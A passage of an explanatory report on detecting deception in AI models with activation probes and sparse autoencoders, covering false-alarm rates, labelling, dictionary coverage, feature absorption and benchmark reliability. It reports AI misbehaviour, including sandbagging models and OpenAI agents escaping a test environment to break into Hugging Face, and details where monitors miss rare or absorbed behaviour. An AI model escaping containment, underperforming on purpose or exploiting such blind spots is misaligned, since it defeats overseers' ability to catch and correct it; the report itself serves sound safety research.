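A reading can easily fail on unfamiliar inputs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Existing designs that worked on short prompts did poorly on long ones, which the team discovered because they had labelled long prompts to test on. New designs largely fixed this, but they did not solve the problem of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, the Deception Team at FAR.AI (2026) suspects that unfamiliar inputs may be harder for probes than for language models that read the transcript, because the language models have broad knowledge of the world.

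If running an SAE took too much computation, everyone would notice. The amount it takes depends on how many latents the overseer needs. In the ReLU and JumpReLU designs, each latent's strength can be computed without the others. If an activation has 5,000 entries, one latent takes about 5,000 multiplications per token, the same as a linear probe. All 34 million latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would take 170 billion per token, at a single layer. An overseer can therefore watch a few chosen latents with little computation, but searching the whole dictionary for surprises takes far more. Following up alarms adds to the total. OpenAI's monitoring system, which combines activation classifiers with AI investigators, adds an estimated 20% to the computing it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

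The last condition matters because developers often keep training a model after researchers have studied it. Under Anthropic's sketch, developers can either show that the latents keep their meanings through the later training or repeat the whole analysis on the finished model. A developer who does neither may be using names that no longer fit the latents. A reading may also lose its meaning if developers use it as a training target.

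### Counting false alarms and misses

Suppose a detector catches 99% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. That sounds accurate, but bad transcripts may be very rare. If there are 100 in a million, the results look like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

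Only about 1% of the alarms are real. At five minutes each, reading them all would take one person about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

A detector's false-positive rate can be much higher per transcript than per token. A detector that wrongly fires on one harmless token in 100,000 would, if its errors were independent, flag about 10% of harmless 10,000-token transcripts.

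If a second check had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, it would cut the 9,999 false alarms to about 100 and still catch 98 of the 100 bad transcripts. Kramár and colleagues also use two checks in sequence, with a language model reading only the prompts that leave the probe uncertain. This costs about a fiftieth as much as having the language model read every prompt.

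Misses are harder to measure than false alarms, because each false alarm gives a reviewer something to examine. By the same formula as for random tests of behaviour, a detector with miss rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of catching all n cases in a test. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the miss rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A detector that catches all of 100 known cases could still plausibly miss 3% of such cases. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda tentatively defines high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. A comparable standard for a detector would be an upper bound of 0.1% on its miss rate. Establishing that bound takes about 3,000 known cases if the detector misses none, or about 4,700 if it misses one.

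The cases must also be independent and resemble the real ones. Anthropic's sketch tests the latents on three models trained to misbehave. Thousands of transcripts from these models could show how well the latents work on those three. But the three models are only three cases of how a model might go wrong, and the exact upper bound for three cases is 63%. Even that bound is optimistic, because the formula assumes a random sample and researchers can only include kinds of misbehaviour they know how to produce.

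### Nobody can look up what a model believes

Both calculations assume that someone knows which transcripts are bad. For deception, this is often the hardest thing to establish. Smith and colleagues worry most about strategic deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. To label a transcript as strategic deception, researchers need to know what the model believes and what it wants. They can assume that a dog wants food and infer its beliefs from what it does, but with a language model they are unsure of both the beliefs and the goals. They therefore rely on substitutes, mainly planted behaviours, controlled inputs and agreement between methods.

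Planted behaviours give researchers the most control, because they know what they trained the model to do. If a tool can't find a planted behaviour, they have good reason to doubt the tool. For example, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), testers couldn't reliably identify models trained to underperform on purpose. Success is harder to interpret, because a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may have learned only a reflex, and a tool that detects the reflex may not detect a plan.

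Researchers can also try to plant a belief by training a model on many documents that treat an invented fact as true. This doesn't always work, so they still have to test whether the model believes the fact. If they also train the model to conceal the belief, they can no longer find out by asking it.

Researchers using controlled inputs change one thing in a prompt, such as whether the model would benefit from lying, and see whether the reading changes. This can show that the reading responds to the change, but not how the model interpreted the prompt. One test of honesty casts the model as a secret service agent and has the President ask whether a secure site has been breached. Gemini 2.5 Pro told him that all was well, which the test would count as dishonest. But its reply began with the agent snapping to attention, as if the model were writing a story. Smith and colleagues found the opposite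 problem when they told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. They had great difficulty getting it to drop the claim, and concluded that the prompt had probably changed its belief about its own identity, in which case calling itself Qwen was a mistake rather than a lie.

The remaining substitute is to compare a reading with another method, such as the model's chain of thought. When a model writes that it intends to deceive someone, the label is usually clear. But researchers who take all their labels from the chain of thought will label any deception the model doesn't write down as honest. A detector that recognised only written statements about deception could then get a perfect score. When methods agree, an error specific to one of them is less likely, but they may all miss the same cases. When they disagree, researchers still have to work out which is wrong.

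Real incidents avoid part of the problem, because investigators can often establish what a model did even if they can't establish why. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is useful evidence about the whole system, but it doesn't show how much the activation probes contributed. OpenAI also already knew about the incident when it expanded the monitoring. And this is a single case; with one success in one trial, the upper bound on the miss rate is 95%.

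### Choosing what to read and certifying a model

Someone who only wants to decide which transcripts to read can tolerate most of these weaknesses. In the example with a million transcripts, about one in 100 flagged transcripts is a real case, compared with one in 10,000 picked at random. Reading the flagged transcripts therefore turns up almost 100 times as many real cases per transcript, even if nobody knows why the detector works.

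NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a system in which activation probes do the first screening. The probes may raise some false alarms, and AI reviewers and investigators then examine what they flag. OpenAI also sends on a random 5% of the activity that the probes pass as harmless. If the probes had missed 60 bad transcripts, that sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one. If they had missed only one, the chance would be 5%. The sample can therefore reveal that a probe often fails, provided the reviewers recognise what they see, but it will seldom catch a rare failure. OpenAI sends all activity from its frontier training runs and from its staff's use of Codex, its coding tool, straight to the AI reviewers rather than relying on the probes to screen it.

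Acting automatically on an alarm requires a much lower false-alarm rate. In Anthropic's sketch, the session ends when one of the most worrying latents fires, and the developer withdraws the model if this happens more than a handful of times. If 1% of transcripts set off false alarms, the developer would withdraw the model after about 500 harmless conversations. Kramár and colleagues, whose probes can interrupt ordinary customers, gave false alarms the most weight when setting their thresholds.

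To certify a model, the developer has to treat the absence of alarms as evidence of safety, so a latent that is missing, misnamed or changed in meaning could undermine the conclusion without anyone noticing. In other industries, developers make such claims in a safety case, usually defined as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting (quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute has adopted almost the same definition for AI. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that going from everyday reliability to the level of aviation takes much more rigour and evidence. They also warn that a coherent document, especially one that AI helped to write, may no longer show that the decision-makers understand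 the system.

In its September 2026 training guidelines, OpenAI describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges the difficulty of making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also uses several layers of protection so that it depends less on any one.

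Developers have been more specific about how to respond to an alarm than about how far to trust a reading. In March 2026, FAR.AI's team was still asking developers whether speed, accuracy or the false-alarm rate mattered most in a lie detector. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI has since told its staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI has also set the 5% rate for random review. Neither figure is a limit on how much deception a probe may miss.

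## Do the features cover everything the model computes?

An overseer who scans a model and sees no alarm needs to know how much of the model the dictionary leaves out. Researchers can measure this in three ways:

- **Variance explained** compares the SAE's reconstructions with the true activations. It equals 1 minus the average squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations. An SAE that always output the average activation would score 0%, and a perfect one would score 100%.
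- **Performance kept** is how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's output replaces the activation and the remaining layers run as usual.
- **Concept coverage** is the share of the model's features for which the dictionary has a latent.

Overseers care most about concept coverage, but it is the hardest to measure because nobody has a list of a model's features to compare with the dictionary. Researchers usually report the other two, and both can be high even when concept coverage is low.

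### High scores with most features missing

Researchers can measure concept coverage exactly if they invent the features themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations with 100 entries each by adding up about 20 features at a time from a list of 3,200 random directions. The most common feature appeared in one activation in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. The researchers then trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, so the dictionaries had the right size and sparsity.

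All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE found 43% of the features, but the other three found only 7–9%, or fewer than 300 of the 3,200. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common.

The training loss gives more weight to common features. Missing a feature that appears in one in 16 activations adds about 20,000 times as much to the average error as missing an equally strong one that appears in one in 300,000. But frequency isn't the whole explanation. When Korznikov and colleagues made every feature equally common, the same three SAEs still explained about 67% of the variance and found almost none of the features, with one matching 3 out of 3,200. The TopK SAE found 99.9%, which the researchers attribute to its strict limit on active latents. An SAE can therefore explain 71% of the variance and miss more than 90% of the features, but these percentages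 may not carry over to real models, because the design of the SAE clearly matters and a language model's features are unlikely to be random directions.

A further problem is that a single direction can account for nearly all the variance in real activations. Many language models produce massive activations, which are huge values in a few entries at a few tokens, often the first one. These values can be nearly the same whatever the text is about. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on ten models, including Qwen-2.5-7B. About 99.89% of the variance in Qwen's activations lay along one direction. The SAE reconstructed that direction almost perfectly, so it explained 99.96% of the total variance even though it explained only 67% of the variance outside that direction.

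Leaving out the first token fixes this in Llama-3.1-8B, where the dominant direction's share falls from 97% to 3%, but not in Qwen, where it stays at 99.7%. Delisle and Tan suggest removing the direction before training the SAE and adding it back to the output afterwards. This cut the error in the rest of Qwen's activations by about a third, but by less than 5% in the other models they tested. Some public dictionaries have a milder version of the problem. In Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction is about twice the reported figure.

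### The GPT-4 dictionary

Measuring how much performance the model keeps can be just as misleading. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4 over 40 billion tokens. Only 7% of the latents were dead, a far smaller share than in Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet.

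GPT-4 kept 98.2% of its performance when it ran on the SAE's output, according to the measure Bricken's group used. This measure compares the increase in loss from using the SAE's output with the increase from deleting the layer's activations. But deletion at this layer destroys most of what the earlier layers have computed, so even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. For example, if deletion raised the loss by 10 units, an SAE that raised it by 0.18 would score 98.2%.

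Gao and colleagues preferred to measure how much compute it would take to train a model that predicted text as badly as GPT-4 did when it ran on the SAE's output. It would take 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4, so by this measure the substitution lost 90% of the training compute. The SAE caused only a small rise in loss, but that is equivalent to losing a lot of training because a language model's loss falls slowly as training compute grows.

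The team also trained many smaller dictionaries to find out how the error depends on the number of latents, n, and the number active on each token, k. They fitted this formula, called a scaling law:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

L is the share of the variance left unexplained. The second term doesn't contain n, so adding latents can't reduce it. With 128 active latents, the second term is about 0.18, and the first is about 0.05 for a dictionary of 16 million. Making that dictionary infinitely large would reduce the unexplained share only from about 23% to 18%. This is a long extrapolation from a fitted curve, and the formula stops working when k gets close to the number of entries in the activation. But the curve fitted substantially better with the second term than without it. This surprised the researchers, who suggested that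 activations might contain some unstructured noise. They also found that larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

### Which concepts have a latent

Nobody can list all of a real model's features, but researchers can check for concepts they know the model has. Templeton and colleagues ran Claude 3 Sonnet on phrases such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude described what made each latent fire, and a person judged whether any description specifically identified the concept. A latent for mid-20th-century physicists and especially Feynman would barely count, while one for mid-20th-century physicists such as Feynman would not.

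Claude could name every London borough and dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. The team then tested 100–200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruit and vegetables. Common concepts almost always had a latent, and rare ones usually didn't. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of a latent was slightly below 1 divided by the number of working latents, which gives roughly these thresholds:

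| Size of dictionary | Working latents | Even chance for a concept that occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 million | Once in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | Once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 12 million | Once in 12 million tokens |

A concept without its own latent may still be represented by a combination of other latents. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. An overseer could use such a combination, but would first have to think to look for it.

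If the pattern continues, a dictionary would need about a billion working latents to have an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Amodei similarly estimates that there are a billion or more features. The 12 million working latents would cover about 1% of a billion. Templeton and colleagues gave no total, but thought their count was probably "orders of magnitude short". Theoretical limits on storage cap how many features a model can have, but can't be used to work out how many it actually has.

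Training data also limits which features an SAE learns. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear about eight times in the eight billion activations Bricken's group used, and about 40 times in the GPT-4 run. Giving such a rare concept its own latent would barely reduce the SAE's training loss.

If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn each feature, its training data has to grow in proportion to the number of latents. Compute grows with the product of the two, so it grows with the square of the number of latents. Going from 12 million working latents to a billion, an increase of about 83 times, would therefore take roughly 7,000 times the compute. In the GPT-4 experiments, the number of tokens needed grew only as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. If that trend held, the increase would take about 1,500 times the compute. But Gao and colleagues point out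 that the trend can't continue forever, since each latent would have fewer and fewer examples to learn from. Templeton and colleagues expected that finding all the features in every layer with current methods would take much more compute than training the model itself.

Rare concepts can matter a great deal for safety. For example, Anthropic's dictionary for Claude Mythos Preview had no latent for awareness of a grader.

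### What the error contains

If reconstruction error came only from features that an SAE hadn't yet learned, larger dictionaries would eventually remove it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this idea on public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. For each SAE, they used 150,000 activations to fit the matrix **B** that best predicted the error from the activation:

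**x** − **x̂** ≈ **Bx**

They then measured how well **B** predicted the error on 97,000 other activations.

Suppose the dictionary lacks a feature whose direction is almost at right angles to the others. Multiplying the activation by a suitable matrix gives the feature's strength times its direction, which is the part the SAE left out. Errors caused by missing features should therefore be largely predictable in this way. On average, about half of the error was predictable, with a range of 15% to 72%. The researchers call the rest nonlinear error.

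In the middle layers of the Gemma models, larger dictionaries had less of the predictable error, as you'd expect if they had learned more features. With a similar number of active latents, the nonlinear error was roughly the same across dictionary sizes. Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on predictable error, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret. Adding the nonlinear error back to the original SAE's output improved the model's predictions by about as much as the size of the error would suggest.

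They infer that nonlinear error probably doesn't consist of features that a larger dictionary would capture, which would help explain the floor in the scaling law. But at some other layers, nonlinear error did fall as dictionaries grew, although there were few SAEs to compare.

The source of the nonlinear error is also unclear. The model may represent some things in ways other than as a sum of features, or the SAE may create the error, since it isn't a linear function and can make nonlinear errors. The researchers partly tested the second explanation by keeping a dictionary's directions but replacing the encoder with a slower, more accurate method of choosing the latents and their strengths. The total error fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed, so a weak encoder doesn't seem to be the main cause. One result favours the linear picture. A linear function of the activation could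 predict the activation's squared length almost perfectly, as it should if the activation is a sum of features almost at right angles.

### Certifying a model through its reconstruction

In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (June 2026), Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal run a model on an SAE's output and use how well it performs to calculate a guaranteed upper limit on the original model's loss. They measure loss in bits per token, where lower is better. Giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability gives a loss of about 16 to 18 bits, depending on the model.

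They first run the SAE on a calibration sample and note which latents it uses. On fresh text, they then measure three things:

- P is the model's loss when it runs on the SAE's output, using only latents that appeared in the calibration sample.
- G is the average gap between the original model's loss and its loss when it runs on the full SAE's output.
- M is the share of fresh inputs that need a latent missing from the calibration sample.

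Leaving aside a margin for sampling error, the limit is:

loss of the original model ≤ P + G + ΔM

Here Δ is the largest possible difference between two losses. To keep it finite, the researchers mix every prediction with an equal-probability guess. For an SAE at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, Δ is about 17 bits and the limit is 6.21 + 0.92 + 17 × 0.0029, or 7.17 bits. The model's measured loss is 5.29 bits. Most of the gap between these figures arises because the formula counts the loss added by the SAE twice, once in P and again in G.

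With the margin for sampling error included, the results for three models were:

| Model | Measured loss | Limit through the SAE | Direct limit, without the SAE | Equal-probability guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 7.19 | 9.18 | 7.62 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 5.94 | 8.34 | 6.34 | 17.97 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.30 | 8.24 | 5.59 | 16.97 |

You can prove a better upper limit on the model's loss without the SAE. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal include the SAE to test whether it preserves enough of the model's behaviour to prove anything about the model. They require the limit to be lower than the loss from giving every token equal probability, which is a weak standard for a language model.

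Even so, in Llama-3-8B the limits at layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 were worse than guessing and would remain so with any amount of test text. When the model ran on the SAE's output at layer 4, its top choice for the next token matched the original model's less than 1% of the time, compared with 67% at layer 30. The early SAEs were less accurate, and the layers after them amplified their errors. The test may also have put some SAEs at a disadvantage, because it kept only the 64 largest latents even if an SAE's design normally allows more. GPT-2 Small showed much smaller differences between layers. The failure at layer 16 of Llama's 32 is awkward because Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet expecting it to contain interesting, abstract features.

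The certificate concerns average loss, so it can't rule out rare failures. Suppose an SAE's output ruined the model's predictions on one passage in a million and preserved them perfectly on the rest. The average loss would change by at most 17 millionths of a bit, and a backdoor that appeared only in those passages could escape notice. The researchers claim only that the SAE preserves predictions, not that its latents mean anything. The certificate also applies only to text like the test sample, which came from English web pages.

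### Text unlike the training data

Overseers will often have to interpret a model on inputs that neither it nor the SAE was trained on. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, studied this with a small model trained on simple stories without typos. They trained SAEs on its activations from the same stories, then tested them on passages with typos. When every word had a typo, nearly 30% more latents fired over a passage. Typos also increased the number of active latents in Llama 3.1 8B, and typos in only 5% of words cut that model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 66.7% to 51.0%.

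Suresh and colleagues interpret the extra latents as spurious concepts that the model infers from the unfamiliar text. They may be right, but in the small experiment the SAE had not been trained on typos either, so it might have reconstructed the unusual activations from latents unrelated to what the model was representing. In both cases, an overseer would have more latents to check and less reason to trust their labels.

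The effect could also serve as a warning. The researchers combine the reconstruction error and the active latents into an "energy score":

F(**x**) = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² / s + Σᵢ fᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

Here s is the median error on the SAE's training data, and pᵢ is how often latent i fires there. If two latents fire equally strongly, one that fires on one training example in a million adds three times as much to the score as one that fires on one in a hundred. They report that successful jailbreaks also stand out as unfamiliar. An overseer could use a high score as a reason to distrust the dictionary's reading and check the transcript another way. But a model that deceived people in ordinary language, using familiar features, might not raise the score.

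### Larger and narrower dictionaries

Supporters of SAEs can reply that larger dictionaries will close these gaps, and they have some evidence. Each larger dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet included rarer concepts, and Gao and colleagues found that their quality measures generally improved with more latents. They also kept the share of dead latents low, which shows that better training can make more of a dictionary useful.

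Part of any increase in dictionary size goes into splitting concepts that the dictionary already covers. A single San Francisco latent in the smallest Claude dictionary became two in the next and 11 in the largest. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary could have a separate latent for every possible activation. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent at a time, but people would learn nothing from it about how the model works. So a larger dictionary can score better on variance explained and performance kept without helping an overseer understand the model better. If nonlinear error does stay constant, some of what the model computes will remain outside the dictionary at any size.

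Developers could instead train a narrower dictionary on text from one domain. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens of general text might occur once in 100,000 tokens of text about computer security. Eight billion tokens of security text would then contain about 80,000 examples instead of eight.

This should work well if a concept's frequency in the SAE's training text is what matters. Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether it was, because their SAEs learned from text much like Claude's own training data. The frequency in Claude's data, which a developer can't change afterwards, might have mattered instead. The artificial experiment by Korznikov and colleagues is encouraging. It involved no language model, so the SAEs' preference for common features can only have come from their own training data.

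Someone still has to choose the domain. That is easy enough for a developer worried about cyberattacks, but a narrow dictionary, like a probe, may miss dangers nobody thought to look for. Deception is also hard to treat as a domain, because a model could deceive people about anything. A developer could collect novels and court records that contain lies, but a dictionary trained on them might learn only how the model represents other people's deception. To learn what happens when the model itself deceives someone, the SAE would need activations from cases where it did, which overseers have trouble finding.

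## Are the features the model's own, and do their names fit?

A latent named "deception" in an SAE's dictionary can mislead the overseer who watches it. The latent may be a product of the SAE's training that matches nothing the model uses, or it may match something the model does use but have the wrong name.

### How a general latent falls silent

One latent in a smaller dictionary often becomes several in a larger one, which researchers call splitting. This happened to the San Francisco latent in Claude 3 Sonnet. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found another example in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. One dictionary had two latents for tokens that start with L, one for lowercase and one for capital. Splitting may also happen when a model stores a concept along a curve, which no single direction can match. Splitting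 makes a dictionary harder to search, but an overseer who finds all the pieces can watch them together.

Absorption, in which a specific latent takes over cases from a more general one, is harder to notice. The training loss encourages this whenever one feature always brings another with it. The word "short", for example, always starts with S. Suppose a model has one feature for the word and another for its first letter, with directions **u** and **v** at right angles and of length 1. On the token "short", the activation contains **u** + **v**, and an SAE can rebuild it in two ways:

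| | Latents that fire on "short" | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | "short" at strength 1, "starts with S" at strength 1 | 2λ |
| Absorbed | One latent along **u** + **v**, at strength √2 | 1.41λ |

Both rebuild the activation exactly, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty. Training therefore favours it, and the "starts with S" latent stays off whenever the word is "short". If the loss penalises the number of active latents instead, the reduction is larger, because the number falls from two to one.

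Chanin and colleagues checked this with four invented features in a 50-dimensional space and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. The researchers then made feature B occur only when feature A did, and changed nothing else. The latent for A now fired only when B was absent. The features were still directions that added together, so absorption can happen even if the linear representation hypothesis is exactly true.

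They found the same thing in Gemma 2 2B, using prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T". In one dictionary, latent 6510 fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", even though the model can spell that word. Latent 1085, which fires on "short" and "SHORT", is active instead. Its direction is only about a fifth as aligned with "starts with S" as latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount.

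To test whether the model used this contribution, the researchers removed latent 1085 and measured how strongly the model still preferred S to other letters. Removing it had a much larger effect than removing any other latent. When they first took the "starts with S" part out of its direction, removing the rest made no significant difference. The model was still using the first letter, but that information had moved to a latent named only for the word.

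If the general latent were for deception and the specific one for faking test results, an overseer watching the general latent would see nothing when the model faked a result. The reconstruction error wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the SAE has left nothing out. A larger dictionary may make this worse, because it has more latents for specific cases that can fire in place of general ones. Absorption became more common as dictionaries grew and as fewer latents were active per token. Chanin and colleagues found it in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and they think their measure undercounts it. But spelling is a special case because each letter covers thousands of words, and the experiment doesn't show how often a latent for deception would fail to fire for this reason.

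### Training a second dictionary

If a dictionary listed the model's own features, a second SAE trained on the same activations should produce much the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. In dictionaries of 131,000 latents for one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents appeared in both. Paulo and Belrose saw the same pattern in several layers of three models, with two datasets and several SAE designs.

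SAEs trained with the L1 penalty agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. Yet in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment on artificial data, the TopK SAE found far more of the true features than the other designs. So agreement between SAEs is a poor measure of accuracy, since a design could make the same mistakes every time.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAEs find a complete list of features that can't be broken down further. They tested completeness by "stitching", which moves latents between dictionaries of different sizes, and concluded that the lists are incomplete. To test whether latents break down further, they trained a second SAE on the directions of the first one's latents instead of on activations. Many latents were combinations of latents from a smaller dictionary.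 Chanin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of this kind, in which a latent for Einstein broke down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

### Comparisons with random models and dictionaries

People can find patterns in almost anything, so a latent that looks meaningful needs a comparison. Bricken and colleagues used a scrambled model for this, and the results suggested that their latents from the original model depended on something it had learned.

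Korznikov and colleagues kept the model unchanged and randomised the dictionary's features instead. These random features matched trained SAEs on three kinds of test, according to the summary in Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). The tests measured how well a language model could explain the features, how well a few of them could classify text, and how well researchers could use the features to edit the model's behaviour.

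The two results are compatible. A trained model's activations may have enough structure that even arbitrary features pick up something recognisable. If so, a high interpretability score shows that the model has learned something about the world, but not that the SAE has found the parts the model uses. To show that it has found them, a developer would have to demonstrate that the SAE outperforms the random dictionary, not just that its latents have sensible names.

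### When the wording changes

Overseers also need a latent to keep firing when its meaning is still present. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with 200 sequences in which a noun gains up to five adjectives. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents that fire on "shovel" in "This is a shovel" should also fire on it in "This is a yellow shovel". Typically, 20–60% of the noun's latents stopped firing, and the share grew with each adjective. The broad pattern held in models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

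This may be partly because an SAE covers only one layer. In the middle layers of the smallest model, about 60% of the lost latents had been active earlier in the computation, so the model may already have used the information. Most of those had scores close to zero on the noun, which suggests that they had weakened rather than been strongly suppressed by the adjective. Absorption doesn't seem to be the main cause, because Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce it, showed much the same pattern.

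Some of the losses may be correct. For instance, a latent that tracks nouns directly after "a" should stop firing when an adjective comes between them. TopK SAEs also limit how many latents can be active at once, so when that limit is reached, any new latent displaces another. But an overseer who treats the active latents as a list of the concepts present would wrongly conclude that many of those concepts had gone.

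Paraphrases are a more direct test because they are meant to leave the whole meaning unchanged. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and averaged the activations over each text. They measured how often a latent that fired on the original also fired on the paraphrase. Latents that fired on at least half of all activations almost always fired on the paraphrase too, but those that fired on 0.5–5% did so only 47% of the time in the final test, which used 1,712 pairs of texts.

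Allowing 128 active latents instead of 32 made the problem worse, reducing the survival rate of the rarer latents on a different set of texts from 65% to 50%. The size of the dictionary made little difference. In the largest dictionary, allowing more active latents also cut the reconstruction error by about a third, so a developer who looked only at that error would have thought the SAE had improved.

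Latents disappear under paraphrase because a TopK SAE keeps only a fixed number of the highest-ranked ones. In one example with a limit of 128, a latent ranked 128th on the original text fell to 155th on a paraphrase that preserved the content, so the SAE set it to zero. Latents closest to the cutoff disappeared 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it. Huang and colleagues added a training term that keeps a latent ranked above its closest competitors when the wording changes. This raised the survival rate from 47% to 56% in GPT-2, but it helped only slightly in a Qwen model and not at all in a Gemma model.

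A paraphrase changes the words, so a latent that tracks wording should sometimes disappear. The experiment also excluded latents that fired on less than 0.5% of activations, because there were too few examples to measure them. It would probably have excluded a latent for something as rare as sabotage.

### Testing the tests

Better SAEs might fix some of these failures, but researchers would need a way to tell which SAEs are better. Chanin audited six measures from SAEBench, the standard collection of tests. He scored the same SAE repeatedly to see how much the results varied, tracked scores during training, and compared scores with the truth on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features.

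Two of the measures failed badly. Targeted Probe Perturbation removes the latents for one category, such as a profession, and checks whether this harms a classifier for that category more than classifiers for others. Spurious Correlation Removal tests whether removing latents can correct a biased classifier. At some settings, both scores fell during training, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Spurious Correlation Removal also gave a perfect dictionary for the artificial data a lower score than it gave 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

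The most reliable type of measure trains a probe on a few latents, and its scores generally rose with SAE quality. But in one version of the test, almost all trained SAEs scored above 99%, even though their average match to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect.

The score for automatically generated names was fairly consistent, with a mean of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004 across repeated runs. Chanin couldn't check its accuracy, because the artificial features had no meanings to name. The score could therefore be consistently wrong, and the results from random dictionaries are a reason to worry that it is.

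He also compared four similar SAE designs, training each three times. Only seven of 34 scores could reliably distinguish the designs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On many of the others, the best design depended on the training run. These comparisons all used one model, Gemma 2 2B, and real features may differ from the artificial ones. For now, though, someone who redesigns an SAE could easily mistake random variation between training runs for an improvement.

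### What a name claims

When people name a latent "deception", they are making three claims. It fires whenever the model deceives someone, it doesn't fire at other times, and changing it makes the model more or less deceptive. Each claim can be true when the others are false. A latent that fires only on lies about money never fires without deception, but it misses other lies. A latent that detects talk of secrets might fire on every lie but also fire when the model discusses secrets honestly, and changing it might not affect how deceptive the model is.

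Researchers measure the first claim by recall, the share of real cases on which the latent fires, and the second by precision, the share of its firings that are real cases. Chanin and colleagues point out that naming latents from their strongest activations can be misleading, and that even more careful studies often check only precision. Looking only at where a latent fires doesn't reveal the cases it misses.

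Their "starts with S" latent shows how much this can hide. It had an F1 score of 0.81, where

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the latent were correct every time it fired, its precision would be 1 and its recall would be 0.68. It would miss almost a third of the tokens that start with S, yet every example of it firing would support its name. In Gemma Scope generally, SAEs with few active latents per token tended to have high precision and low recall, while those with many tended to have low precision and high recall. An overseer would prefer few active latents to limit false alarms, but many to rule something out.

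### Steering at more than one strength

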